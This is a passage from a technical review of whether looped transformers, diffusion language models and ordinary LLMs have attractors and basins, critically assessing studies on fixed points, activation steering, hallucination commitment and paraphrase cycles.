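Cosine similarity is also an imperfect test of convergence because it ignores the length of the state vector. In some untrained networks, Blayney and colleagues found that the state grew without limit while its direction barely changed, so it appeared to converge by this measure.

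In the three models that settled, the state moves through a series of positions within each pass, one after each layer, and visits the same positions on the next pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory, but it is not a limit cycle of the repeated rule. The state has reached a fixed point of the block as a whole, and the cycle is visible only between the block's layers.

Once the state has stopped moving, the Jacobian's eigenvalues show whether it is stable. Huginn uses 5,280 numbers per token, so the Jacobian for a 100-token prompt would have about 280 billion entries. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) estimates the largest eigenvalue without writing out the whole Jacobian. For each of 30 prompts, the method runs a loop 32 times and computes the estimate from how the rule changes chosen small displacements. The estimate describes a fixed point only if the state has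 stopped moving by the 32nd run.

Some researchers report an easier quantity. For models that do not normalise the state between loops, one can write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + N(x_t, e)$$

where $N$ contains everything nonlinear. Blayney and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of $A$ had a magnitude of 0.45 to 0.52 in three retrofitted models. But *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the full Jacobian has a different and generally larger value. The rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + \tanh(x_t)$, for example, has $A = 0.5$, but its slope at the fixed point 0 is 1.5, so that point is unstable.

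None of this shows how large the basin is. For that, the loop has to start from different places. Restarting it does the same job as a push in the middle of a run, because the rule depends only on $e$ and the current state and takes no account of how many steps have passed. (Geiping and colleagues tried giving the block the step number as well, but those models could not run beyond their trained depth.)

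Even random starting states could all lie in one basin, because random vectors drawn in the same way in a space with thousands of dimensions have almost the same length. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) uses a harder test. It starts the loop for one input from the fixed points of other inputs and measures how well the end states line up. It also searches for starting states that lead to a different end state. This search failed in networks that scored highly on the first test and easily succeeded in those that scored poorly.

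A stable fixed point also shows little about how the model found its answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports on 64 trained looped transformers that all answered perfectly on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Measurements taken after the loop had converged could not distinguish the models that did well on longer inputs from those that did badly, because every loop at a fixed point leaves the state unchanged, however the model got there.

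### Stability from training and architecture

Huginn's training probably encouraged it to settle. Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of loops $r$ for each sequence, usually somewhat below 32 but occasionally much higher, and minimised the average loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\, L\big(m_\theta(x, r),\, x'\big)$$

Here $m_\theta(x,r)$ is the model's prediction after $r$ loops, and $x'$ is the text it should have predicted. A model that reached a good state at loop 30 and then left it for a bad one would do poorly whenever the number of loops drawn was 45. One simple way to avoid this is to reach a good state that stops changing. The random starting states add a similar pressure, because the model must predict well from all of them.

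It is therefore unsurprising that Huginn settles and that its starting state makes little difference. But the training did not require a fixed point. The loss depends only on the predictions, so the state can keep moving, even in an orbit, if the movement doesn't affect the output of the last layers.

Training with varied loop counts does not guarantee stability. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with varying numbers of loops, up to 16, and replaced the matrix $A$ with a single number, $\rho$, that set how much of the old state carried over. With $\rho = 0.25$, the state stayed stable and the predictions remained about as good well beyond 16 loops, but with $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

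A loop can also settle without such training. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer networks with random weights and found that most designs converged if they received the input at every loop, while none converged without it. As with Fumero and colleagues' untrained autoencoders, convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a network has been trained.

*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* describes a model, trained with a fixed number of loops, that gives useful answers before reaching any fixed point.

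### Wrong answers that hold

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) provides stronger evidence because it can have two resting states for the same input. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) studied a version trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and altered copies of them. The model starts from a fixed state and applies the same module repeatedly with the puzzle as input, without random sampling. It solves 55% of the test puzzles.

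Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each pass. On a single puzzle, it usually drops to a moderate level, stays there for many passes, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. In some failures the state wandered or oscillated, and in others it converged to a fixed point that gave a wrong answer.

Ren and Liu took one puzzle that the model solved only after a long delay and mapped where the model's state went from different starting points. States that started closer to the correct resting point reached it within one or two passes, while those that started closer to the wrong one moved towards it and stayed for a long and variable time, sometimes for the whole run. A clear boundary separated the two regions. The puzzle, the weights and the rule were the same on both sides, so neither a constant bias nor the constant input can explain the difference.

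The wrong point in that example may not be an attractor, however. HRM eventually left it and solved the puzzle with a fixed input and no noise, so the point may have been a saddle or a region of slow movement. The cases in which the model converged to a wrong answer and stayed there are better candidates for attractors. Jacobian eigenvalues at both kinds of point would help tell them apart.

The map also covers only a plane in a state space with many more dimensions. When Ren and Liu pushed the state in arbitrary directions, the model usually became unstable, though sometimes the push helped it solve a puzzle it had failed before. The basins may therefore be much narrower in some directions than the map suggests.

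Ren and Liu offer an explanation for the wrong answers that resembles Hopfield's energy. They count how often a digit appears more than once in any row, column or box:

$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $d$ over the digits, so a row with three 7s adds 2. In Ren and Liu's example, the wrong resting point was a shallow local minimum of $E$. Along a straight path from it to the correct one, $E$ rose slightly and then fell to zero. Unlike Hopfield, they have no proof that every update lowers $E$, and they say it would be premature to claim that the model minimises it.

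Correct answers were not always stable either. On very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, HRM kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one. These puzzles were unlike any in its training, and for some of them the correct answer was evidently not an attractor.

Ren and Liu stopped the drift away from correct answers by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. Accuracy on the hard puzzles rose to 59.9%. The architecture stayed the same, so the change in stability came from the training data.

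The researchers also raised accuracy by giving the original HRM nine relabelled copies of each puzzle, for instance with all the 3s and 7s exchanged, and taking a majority vote among the runs that finished. This solved 73.2% of the puzzles. They describe relabelling as a way to escape false attractors, but it changes the input and therefore the rule that updates the model's state, so the copies may have different attractors. The result shows that some versions of a puzzle are easier for HRM than others, but it does not measure how hard it is to leave a basin.

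### A feedback loop that repeats itself

A continuous diffusion language model starts with a random vector for each position in the text, removes noise from all of the vectors over a series of steps, and converts them into words only at the end. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why ELF, one family of these models, repeats phrases when it writes without a prompt. In one sample, "button on the top" appeared eight times.

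At each step, ELF predicts what the finished vectors will be and feeds that prediction into the next step, a technique known as self-conditioning:

$$x_k = X_\theta(z_{k-1}, t_k;\ x_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prediction, $z$ is the current set of noisy vectors and $t$ is the noise level. Both $z$ and $x$ carry over from step to step, so the state includes both.

Zhang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already occurred in the same text. ELF-B, the version they studied most, averaged 7.28%. The share was above 1.92% in 90% of its samples, but in only 5% of the BBC news articles they used for comparison.

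The feedback contributes to the repetition. In a comparison on one set of samples, the repetition rate was 7.22% with full feedback, 4.62% with the feedback scaled to 60% and 0.09% with none, although removing it completely also badly damaged the grammar. Switching the feedback off halfway through gave a final rate of 0.66%. In separate runs with full feedback, the model's predictions already had a rate of 7.5% at the halfway point, so the repetition apparently fades unless the feedback continues.

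To find out whether the loop has an attractor, Zhang and colleagues froze everything else. They stopped 100 runs for each of five random seeds 85% of the way through and held $z$ and the noise level fixed. They then averaged the prediction over all positions in the text to get a single vector $u$, fed $u$ back to every position, averaged the new prediction, and repeated this 200 times. If $g$ is the resulting update rule, the relative residual is

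$$\frac{\lVert g(u) - u \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

It fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009. The frozen rule therefore moves $u$ from where the model left it to very near a fixed point.

They next estimated how the loop responds to small changes in the feedback. The largest response factor was below 1, so changes shrank in every direction they measured. At 40% of the way through, the two slowest-shrinking directions had equal factors. By 80%, the largest factor was about three times the second largest, so changes along the slowest-shrinking direction outlasted the rest.

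Such a direction can amplify a small constant push. In a simplified linear model, the displacement from the fixed point follows $a_{k+1} = J a_k + f$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the feedback and $f$ is a constant push from the rest of the denoising process. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$, the displacement settles at

$$a_\infty = \frac{f}{1 - \mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, this is ten times the push. On this account, a steady bias and the feedback together produce the effect. Samples with feedback further along the dominant direction tended to repeat more, which links the effect to repetition.

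Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer the model away from repetition. They ranked 4,096 samples by how much they repeated, subtracted the average feedback of the least repetitive quarter from that of the most repetitive quarter, and scaled the result to length 1. Subtracting half of this vector from the feedback at every step reduced ELF-B's repetition from 7.28% to 4.48% with almost no change in grammar. In the single-set comparison, the original rate was 7.22%. Steering with this vector gave 4.52%, compared with 8.62% for a random direction and 7.82% for a direction computed from shuffled repetition scores. The method also worked on two other models, LangFlow and Plaid.

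These controls show that the direction matters, but not that it works by moving the model out of an attractor. A direction chosen to separate repetitive samples from others might reduce repetition with or without an attractor. The chosen direction was only partly aligned with the loop's dominant direction (cosine similarity of about 0.5), and steering along the dominant direction reduced repetition less consistently. Subtracting a vector at every step also changes the update rule, whereas a perturbation test would involve subtracting it once and checking whether the repetition returned.

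### What the frozen loop leaves out

The frozen experiment shows that the average prediction settles, but not that it settles on repetitive text, because averaging vectors discards their order and repeated phrases depend on order. The experiment also followed each sample from only one starting value, so it does not show how large the basin is or whether there are other basins.

The real model may also finish long before it gets near the fixed point. ELF's standard run has 64 steps, of which only about ten remain at the point where Zhang and colleagues froze it. If the residual fell at a steady rate, it shrank by about 3.5% per iteration, so ten iterations would reduce it by 30%. Repetition also rose from 2.17% with 32 steps to 7.28% with 64 and 15.29% with 128, as one would expect if shorter runs stopped before reaching the fixed point.

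In the full sampler, $z$ and the noise level change at every step and move the fixed point with them. The prediction $x$ also alters $z$, which then alters the next prediction. Holding $z$ fixed removes that second loop, which could be unstable even if the first is stable. Suppose that $x$ and $z$ are single numbers that follow

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{k+1} \\ z_{k+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_k \\ z_k \end{pmatrix}$$

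A change in $x$ halves at every step if $z$ is held fixed, but when both can change, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5, so most small changes grow.

Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as local and do not claim that it covers the whole denoising process. They found that, late in real runs, the prediction's main direction of movement had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the loop's dominant direction. ELF can run without added noise during sampling, which would allow a direct test. Two runs from the same starting noise would then be identical, so the stochastic floor would be zero. A researcher could change the feedback once in one run, let everything else evolve normally, and check whether the two runs converge before the last step.

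## Basins claimed inside ordinary language models

An ordinary transformer has no such loop. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses each of its 32 layers once per token. Without a layer 33, researchers can't test whether the activations would stay where layer 32 left them, so the long-run behaviour across layers is undefined. They could feed the output back into the first layer, but that would create a looped model, and Llama was not trained to work as one.

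Some researchers still report attractors or basins in ordinary language models, based on three findings. Prompts on the same subject produce similar activations by some middle layer. Small changes to the activations have little effect on the output. A model that could answer a question in two ways tends to continue with whichever answer it starts. None of these findings implies the others, and each could occur without an attractor.

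### Drawing together without a resting point

A stack of different layers can bring states closer together without moving them towards a resting point. Suppose a number passes through three layers that each halve it, after which the first and third add 10 and the second subtracts 10. Two numbers that start at 0 and 8 end at 7.5 and 8.5, so the distance between them falls from 8 to 1. Repeating the first or third layer alone would bring any number towards an attractor at 20, and repeating the second alone would bring it towards one at −20. But the two numbers end near neither value, and a fourth layer that halved them and subtracted 10 would move them to about −6.

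Contraction across layers is therefore a weaker claim than attraction, but researchers can measure it. In a transformer, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. Every layer had eigenvalues with magnitude above 1, so none was a contraction. Even in the middle layers of Llama, where such eigenvalues were least common, they made up 17% to 30% of the total.

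Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together to see what the whole stack does to a small change. They summarised the result by its effective rank, which counts how many directions carry most of the change:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the stack stretches the $i$-th direction. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank was 6.7. Almost any small change therefore ends up along about seven directions.

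This funnelling can occur without the shrinking distances that attraction requires, even though it looks like the approach to an attractor. Effective rank measures only how changes in different directions compare in size. If each of ten layers doubles changes in one direction and leaves those in a second direction alone, a change in the first direction ends up 1,024 times longer and the effective rank falls almost to 1, although no change has become smaller.

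Training produces the funnel. With the same architecture, OLMo's effective rank across the whole stack was about 326 with random weights and about 42 at the end of pretraining. The funnel also depends on more than the eigenvalues. When Fernando and Guitchounts kept every layer's eigenvalues but removed the part of each Jacobian that makes it stretch inputs differently from what those eigenvalues imply, Llama's effective rank rose from about 7 to about 45. The eigenvalue test for an attractor at a fixed point is therefore not very informative about a stack whose layers each act once.

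### Prompts that gather by subject

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) propose that the layers act as contractions, with a separate attractor for each concept. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter. A question about Gandalf and a question about Mount Doom share few words, but by layer 24 their activations were close together and well away from those for the other worlds. Programming languages separated most clearly at layer 19, books at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27. Similar groups appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

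Their theory comes from iterated function systems, which are collections of contractions that someone applies repeatedly. A contraction brings every pair of points closer by at least some fixed proportion, so repeating it leads from any start to a single fixed point. For each concept, Chytas and Singh approximate the journey from layer 0 to the chosen layer by repeating one simple map:

$$\phi(V) = MV + t$$

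They choose the matrix $M$, the vector $t$ and the number of repetitions so that the map reproduces the observed activations as closely as possible, while requiring $M$ to be a contraction.

The condition guarantees an attractor whatever the data, and even a good fit would not be evidence of one. If $M$ is zero, the map satisfies the condition and sends every prompt to $t$. If $t$ is also the average of a group of activations, the only error is the spread of the group, so any tight group fits well. A stricter test would drop the condition and check whether the fitted $M$ is still a contraction. It would also check whether repeating the map predicts the activations in the intermediate layers, which the fit doesn't use.

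The rest of the paper defines a concept's attractor more simply, as the average activation of its prompts at one layer. Chytas and Singh pick the layer that maximises the distance between the averages of different concepts minus the spread within each concept. This choice favours the separation that the plots show. It also means the groups are no better separated at any later layer, whereas states in a basin should keep approaching their attractor, or at least stay near it.

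Classification by meaning would produce the same groups. A model can better predict what follows a question about Gandalf if it represents the subject in a form that doesn't depend on the wording. An image classifier also runs once from input to output, and it has to give different photographs of a cat similar activations before it can label them all "cat". When Chytas and Singh converted the average for the Harry Potter prompts into words, they got "wizard", "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. This is good evidence that the average represents the subject, but it doesn't show that the layers would return an activation to that average after it had been displaced.

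They tested the averages mainly by putting them to use. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. Adding the average for another programming language at layer 19 made the model translate code with no instruction to do so. Chytas and Singh describe such steering with the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \lambda(y - x)$$

where $f$ is the model's own behaviour and $y$ is the target. But the second term pulls $x$ towards $y$ even if $f$ has no attractor there, so the pull comes from the experimenter. A rival steering method based on differences between paired texts reduced the same toxicity score to 39.5. The success of the steering shows that the averages are useful directions, and Chytas and Singh themselves offer the attractor view only as a "meaningful (or at worst, plausible) explanation".

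A perturbation test would push the activation for a Gandalf question part of the way towards the Narnia group a few layers before layer 24. If the layers in between draw activations towards an attractor, the pushed activation should be closer to the unpushed one at layer 24 than it was right after the push, and a large enough push should make it end in the Narnia group instead.

### Activations that resist a push

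*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another and recorded the model's output. In trained models, the output stayed almost the same for much of the way and then changed abruptly. Networks with random weights didn't have these stable regions, and the boundaries between regions grew sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts fell in different regions, which led to different next-token predictions.

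A boundary like this is good evidence for a basin in a recurrent network, because the network's own dynamics have to hold it in the state after the push. In a stack of layers that runs only once, the boundary shows that the layers sort their inputs into groups, as any classifier does.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far the resistance extends in different directions, using six models including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated an activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. They then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved from its value without the rotation. Small rotations had little effect, and the researchers recorded the angle at which the effect crossed a threshold.

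Some of the directions represented concepts. For gender, for instance, they subtracted the average activation for prompts with "she" from the average for matching prompts with "he". They modelled the response to a push as depending on

$$\sum_i w_i\, |v_i|^p$$

where $v_i$ is the part of the push along direction $i$ and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If $p = 2$, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions crosses the threshold at the same size of push as either one alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be bigger by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The average for concept directions was about 2.3, which makes the mixture about 5% bigger. For random directions, and for those that PCA found, $p$ was close to 2.

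The models therefore react slightly more readily to a push towards one concept than to a push towards a blend of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Because the features cannot all be perpendicular, each one produces a faint false signal in others, and the layers need to suppress faint signals while letting strong ones through. A unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold can do this in one step. Its output stays at zero after any push that leaves the input below the threshold, but nothing draws the input back to an earlier value.

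Normalisation could also make a push fade. Each layer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before using it, so the layer's output depends on the vector's direction but hardly on its length. Suppose a push of length 1 turns an activation of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees. If later layers increase the activation's length to 100 without changing the push, the angle falls to about 0.6 degrees. After rescaling, the push is then about a tenth as large as it was before, even though no layer has corrected it.

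Normalisation alone cannot account for all the findings, however. In this example, a push half as large would have half the effect at every layer, so there would be no flat region with an abrupt edge. Growth in a shared direction would also bring prompts on all subjects together instead of sorting them into groups. And untrained networks with the same normalisation layers showed neither the stable regions nor OLMo's later degree of funnelling. Normalisation may still strengthen these effects once training has shaped the weights.

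### The barrier between two activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for basins, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and used Llama 3 8B Instruct for an experiment on refusals. They note that language models keep writing coherent text after crude changes to their activations, and suggest that the layers steer disturbed activations back to regions where the model works well.

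To map these regions, they rotate an activation $x$ through a full circle towards a direction $u$ perpendicular to it:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert \left(u \sin\theta + \hat{x} \cos\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1, so every point on the circle has the same length as $x$. Each point then goes through one or more layers, and two quantities are measured. Norm growth is the output's length divided by the input's length. Speed is how far the output moves for a small change in the angle $\theta$, so a low speed means the layers compress neighbouring points.

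The comparison used three kinds of synthetic activation. Norm-matched activations point in random directions, with lengths drawn to match the mean and variance of natural lengths. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation. Gaussian activations are random vectors with the same averages and correlations between coordinates as natural activations. The norm-matched activations are the easiest to tell apart from natural ones, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is unlike anything the model normally processes.

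Natural activations sat in a region of modest norm growth surrounded by much higher growth, and many sat at a small local peak within it. The norm-matched vectors fell outside such regions. The shuffled and Gaussian vectors fell inside, but without the local peak. Finlayson and colleagues measure the separation by AUROC, here the probability that a random natural activation ranks above a random synthetic one by norm growth, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Against Gaussian vectors, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen, but it was only 0.555 at Llama's layer 31.

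As synthetic activations passed through further layers, their norm growth approached that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. But if the layers add much the same vector to every activation, like the constant bias in chain A, that vector will eventually make up a large part of each one, and all activations will look more natural. Norm growth is a single number, so its recovery cannot show whether a disturbed activation returned to its original position or moved to a standard one. To find out, researchers would have to push natural activations by known amounts and track their distance from the unpushed ones through the layers.

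The barrier measure is based on speed along a circle through two activations. For pairs of natural activations, speed measured across several layers (16 to 19 in Llama) was low near each activation and peaked between them. Finlayson and colleagues call this peak a velocity barrier. Pairs of Gaussian or shuffled activations usually shared one low-speed region, which counts as a barrier of zero. In a test with 128 natural pairs, barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. Speed through a single layer did not distinguish natural from synthetic activations, so the difference builds up over several layers.

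A speed barrier doesn't show where states would go if the rule were repeated. For example, the single unit that follows $x \to \tanh(2x)$ has a low-speed region around each of its two attractors and a barrier between them. The rule $x \to 3 + \tanh(2x)$ has the same slope as the first rule at every point, and therefore the same barrier, but repeating it leads from every starting point to a single attractor at about 4. Speed measures how the layers separate their inputs, and a classifier also has to stretch the space between categories. Synthetic pairs may lack a barrier because training didn't require the model to distinguish them.

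Finlayson and colleagues also used the barriers to make a prediction, which is stronger evidence that the regions matter. They made Llama switch from English to Chinese by adding the difference between its average activations for the two languages. If each language has its own low-speed region, the best amount to add should be the amount that moves a given activation to the lowest-speed point of the Chinese region. They compared this adaptive rule with a fixed amount tuned on 1,000 activations, and tested both on 10,000 new tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages.

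| Method | Non-Chinese next tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese next tokens, other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed amount | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned fixed amount | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive amount | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible amount for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive rule beat the tuned amount by 0.6 percentage points on Wikipedia and 1.6 on other pages, a small but statistically significant improvement. The rule needed no tuning except in the few cases with no second low-speed region, where it used the tuned amount. The improvement shows that the speed map contains information about the model's next token, but a classifier would give the same advantage, because an activation well inside the Chinese category is safer than one near its edge.

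In another experiment, they used only one question, a harmless one about why the sky is blue, and pushed the activation for the first token of the answer into a region associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations for later tokens mostly fell in the refusal region too, although nobody pushed them. This could mean that the state maintains itself, but the later tokens could also draw on the refusal the model had already begun to write. Some of the speed and norm measurements avoid this problem by removing the preceding text. They are cleaner evidence about the layers, but they don't show what keeps a refusal going.

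### Committing to an answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) studied what keeps a language model on an answer once it has begun it. He gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, 61 prompts likely to produce false statements and sampled 20 continuations of each. A program searched each continuation for phrases that marked it as correct or hallucinated, and put the rest in a third category. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, when the model completed a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes gave Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes Yangon.

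Both kinds of answer come from the same prompt, so the difference between them must come from random sampling. The two sets of runs had identical probabilities for the first token, but in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, their average probabilities had clearly separated by the second token. Akarlar interprets this as the model falling into one of two basins.

He tested the idea with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. At a chosen layer and step, he replaced the newest token's activation in a correct run with the one from a hallucinated run of the same prompt, then let the model continue. He also did the reverse. Each combination of layer, step and direction had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

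Patching a hallucinated activation into a correct run produced a hallucinated answer in 87.5% of trials at layer 20, the most effective layer. Patching a correct activation into a hallucinated run produced a correct answer in 33.3% of trials at layer 24, the most effective layer in that direction. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that the basin for hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave, and that the basin for correct answers is only metastable.

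Akarlar reports that fresh, unpatched samples were correct 10.4% of the time, which is a suitable baseline for the correction rate. Patching in a correct activation from an unrelated prompt gave 12.5%, as did patching in another hallucinated activation from the same prompt. With so few trials, the best correction rate differed from the rate for fresh samples ($p = 0.025$) but not conclusively from the rate for unrelated patches ($p = 0.056$), and he did not adjust for having tried 28 layers.

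The 87.5% corruption rate needs a different baseline: how often the model hallucinates without a patch. Across all 27 prompts, 297 of 540 continuations (55%) were hallucinated. The eight prompts used for patching may have had a higher rate. If the 10.4% baseline comes from those eight, up to 89.6% of their fresh samples could have been hallucinated, so the corruption rate might be no higher than the rate without a patch.

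An asymmetry can therefore arise without any basins. Suppose every run ends in a hallucination with probability 0.9, regardless of any patching. An experimenter would record a corruption rate of 90% and a correction rate of 10%, a ratio of nine to one, while Akarlar's best rates have a ratio of 2.6. The experiment lacks a control that patches activations from one correct run into another correct run of the same prompt. Any hallucinations that followed would come from later sampling or the patching procedure, so their rate would provide a baseline for the corruption rate.

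Repeats of the same experiment show how uncertain the rates are. Patching layer 20 at the first generated token corrupted 87.5% of runs in the comparison of layers, but 58.3% in the comparison of intervention lengths. For correction at the same layer and step, different parts of the paper report success rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. Akarlar acknowledges that the intervals are wide and calls for at least 100 trials per condition.

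These variations also weaken his finding that a sustained patch works better. Correction at layer 20 rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, a difference of five trials out of 24. The direction of the result is plausible, but it may be due more to the text than to a basin. Once the model has generated "Yangon", the word stays in the context, and the model processes it again at each later step. A patch changes only one activation at one layer. The text therefore works like a steady input against the patch, and patching more steps counteracts that input for longer.

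Akarlar reports a similar result from preliminary work. When he removed a direction associated with hallucination from the activations, the model rebuilt it within two or three steps. This would count as a return after a push if the activations were the whole state. But the false answer was presumably still in the text, so the model could compute the direction again from it. His formal description has the same weakness, because it treats the activation at one layer as the whole state. He lists as a limitation that the first differing token changes the input to every later step.

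The persistent text explains why both correct and false answers persist, so it cannot explain the asymmetry between them. The simpler candidate explanation for the asymmetry is the model's general tendency to hallucinate on these prompts. To separate the effect of the text from that of the activations, one could replace "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" in the context and recompute everything that depends on it. If the next sentence then describes Naypyidaw, the text alone was keeping the model to its answer. One could also block the model's access to the city's name after a few tokens, much as Jaca and colleagues did with their altered prompt in *Chaos in reason*. The later tokens might still show which answer the model had given, so a fair test would have to block or neutralise those too.

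Akarlar also claims that the prompt selects the basin before the model writes anything. A linear predictor using the activations at the end of the prompt estimated each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. However, prompts about invented people and places led to hallucinations 89% of the time, compared with 23% for factual prompts. Within the invented category the correlation was −0.05, and among prompts containing a false premise it was −0.20. The predictor had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt, and Akarlar agrees that its signal comes mainly from differences between groups.

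### Input-driven models and self-driven cortex

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (Thornhill, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from August 2026, compares language models with brains. Its method separates changes in activity caused by input from those a system generates through its own recurrent connections. Thornhill applied it to cortical recordings from animals making decisions and to five language models working out answers in several steps. Input dominated in all five models, while the system's own dynamics dominated in every neural dataset. When an animal committed to a perceptual decision, the self-generated part grew stronger. The models showed no comparable attractor and committed only at their output layer.

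A peer-reviewed study of rats judging sounds gives some independent support to the cortical half of this result. Elliott, DePasquale, Brody and colleagues found that activity in the frontal cortex and striatum first followed the sensory input and then came under the control of the circuit's own dynamics. They propose that this change marks the moment of decision.

Much of the contrast with language models may come from what researchers can observe. They know everything that enters a language model, but in the cortex, signals from unrecorded cells can be mistaken for the circuit's own dynamics, as in Qian and colleagues' simulations. *InputDSA*, a method for comparing dynamical systems, addresses a related error, in which two similar systems appear different because they receive different inputs. As a control, Thornhill also compared recurrent and feedforward networks that were equally accurate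 on the same task, and one of his measures separated them by architecture. That measure would probably group a model that uses each layer once per token with the feedforward networks, whether or not feeding its text back token by token produces attractors.

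## A model repeatedly rewriting or continuing its own text

An ordinary language model gains a repeating update rule when a program feeds its text back to it. In the simplest such loop, the model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on. Its input at each step is only the latest version, so that version is the whole state of the loop. Earlier versions don't accumulate in the context, so the loop can return to an earlier state, which most chatbot conversations cannot do.

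### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models repeatedly paraphrase text for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidate paraphrases, and the most probable one became the input for the next round. The models were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The main tests used 1,000 English sentences and, for four of the models, 400 Chinese ones. Further tests used 300 English paragraphs.

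They compared versions by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. They scaled it so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. If $T_i$ is the version after round $i$ and there are $M$ rounds, their periodicity score is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(T_1, T_3) + d(T_2, T_4) + \cdots + d(T_{M-2}, T_M)}{M-2}$$

A score of 1 means every version exactly matches the one two rounds earlier. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

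The score alone cannot identify a cycle, because a loop that had stopped changing would also score 1. The evidence for alternation comes from grids comparing every version with every other. For all the models, even-numbered versions resembled each other, and so did odd-numbered ones. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) distinguishes the two cases directly with a score equal to the average distance between successive versions minus the average distance between versions two steps apart. A loop that has stopped scores zero. His paraphrasing loop also alternated.

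An average score doesn't show how often a loop ends in a cycle, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their texts did. Many of the repeats were only approximate. For example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7 it wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating the minority, and in round 8 that it "acts as a protection to stop" this. In round 9 the model called the filibuster a safeguard again, but kept the word "simple", which it had added before "majority" in round 8.

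The alternation persisted through several changes to the procedure. With GPT-4o-mini, raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made the versions differ more, but the two-step pattern was still visible. Still higher temperatures produced nonsense. The pattern also persisted when the program picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when it switched among four models, so one model's quirks or one prompt's wording cannot fully explain it. A prompt asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Versions two rounds apart then differed by 0.33 on average, about half the distance between a text and a direct paraphrase of it (0.68).

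The selection rule does contribute. When Wang and colleagues passed on a random candidate instead of the most probable one, periodicity fell.

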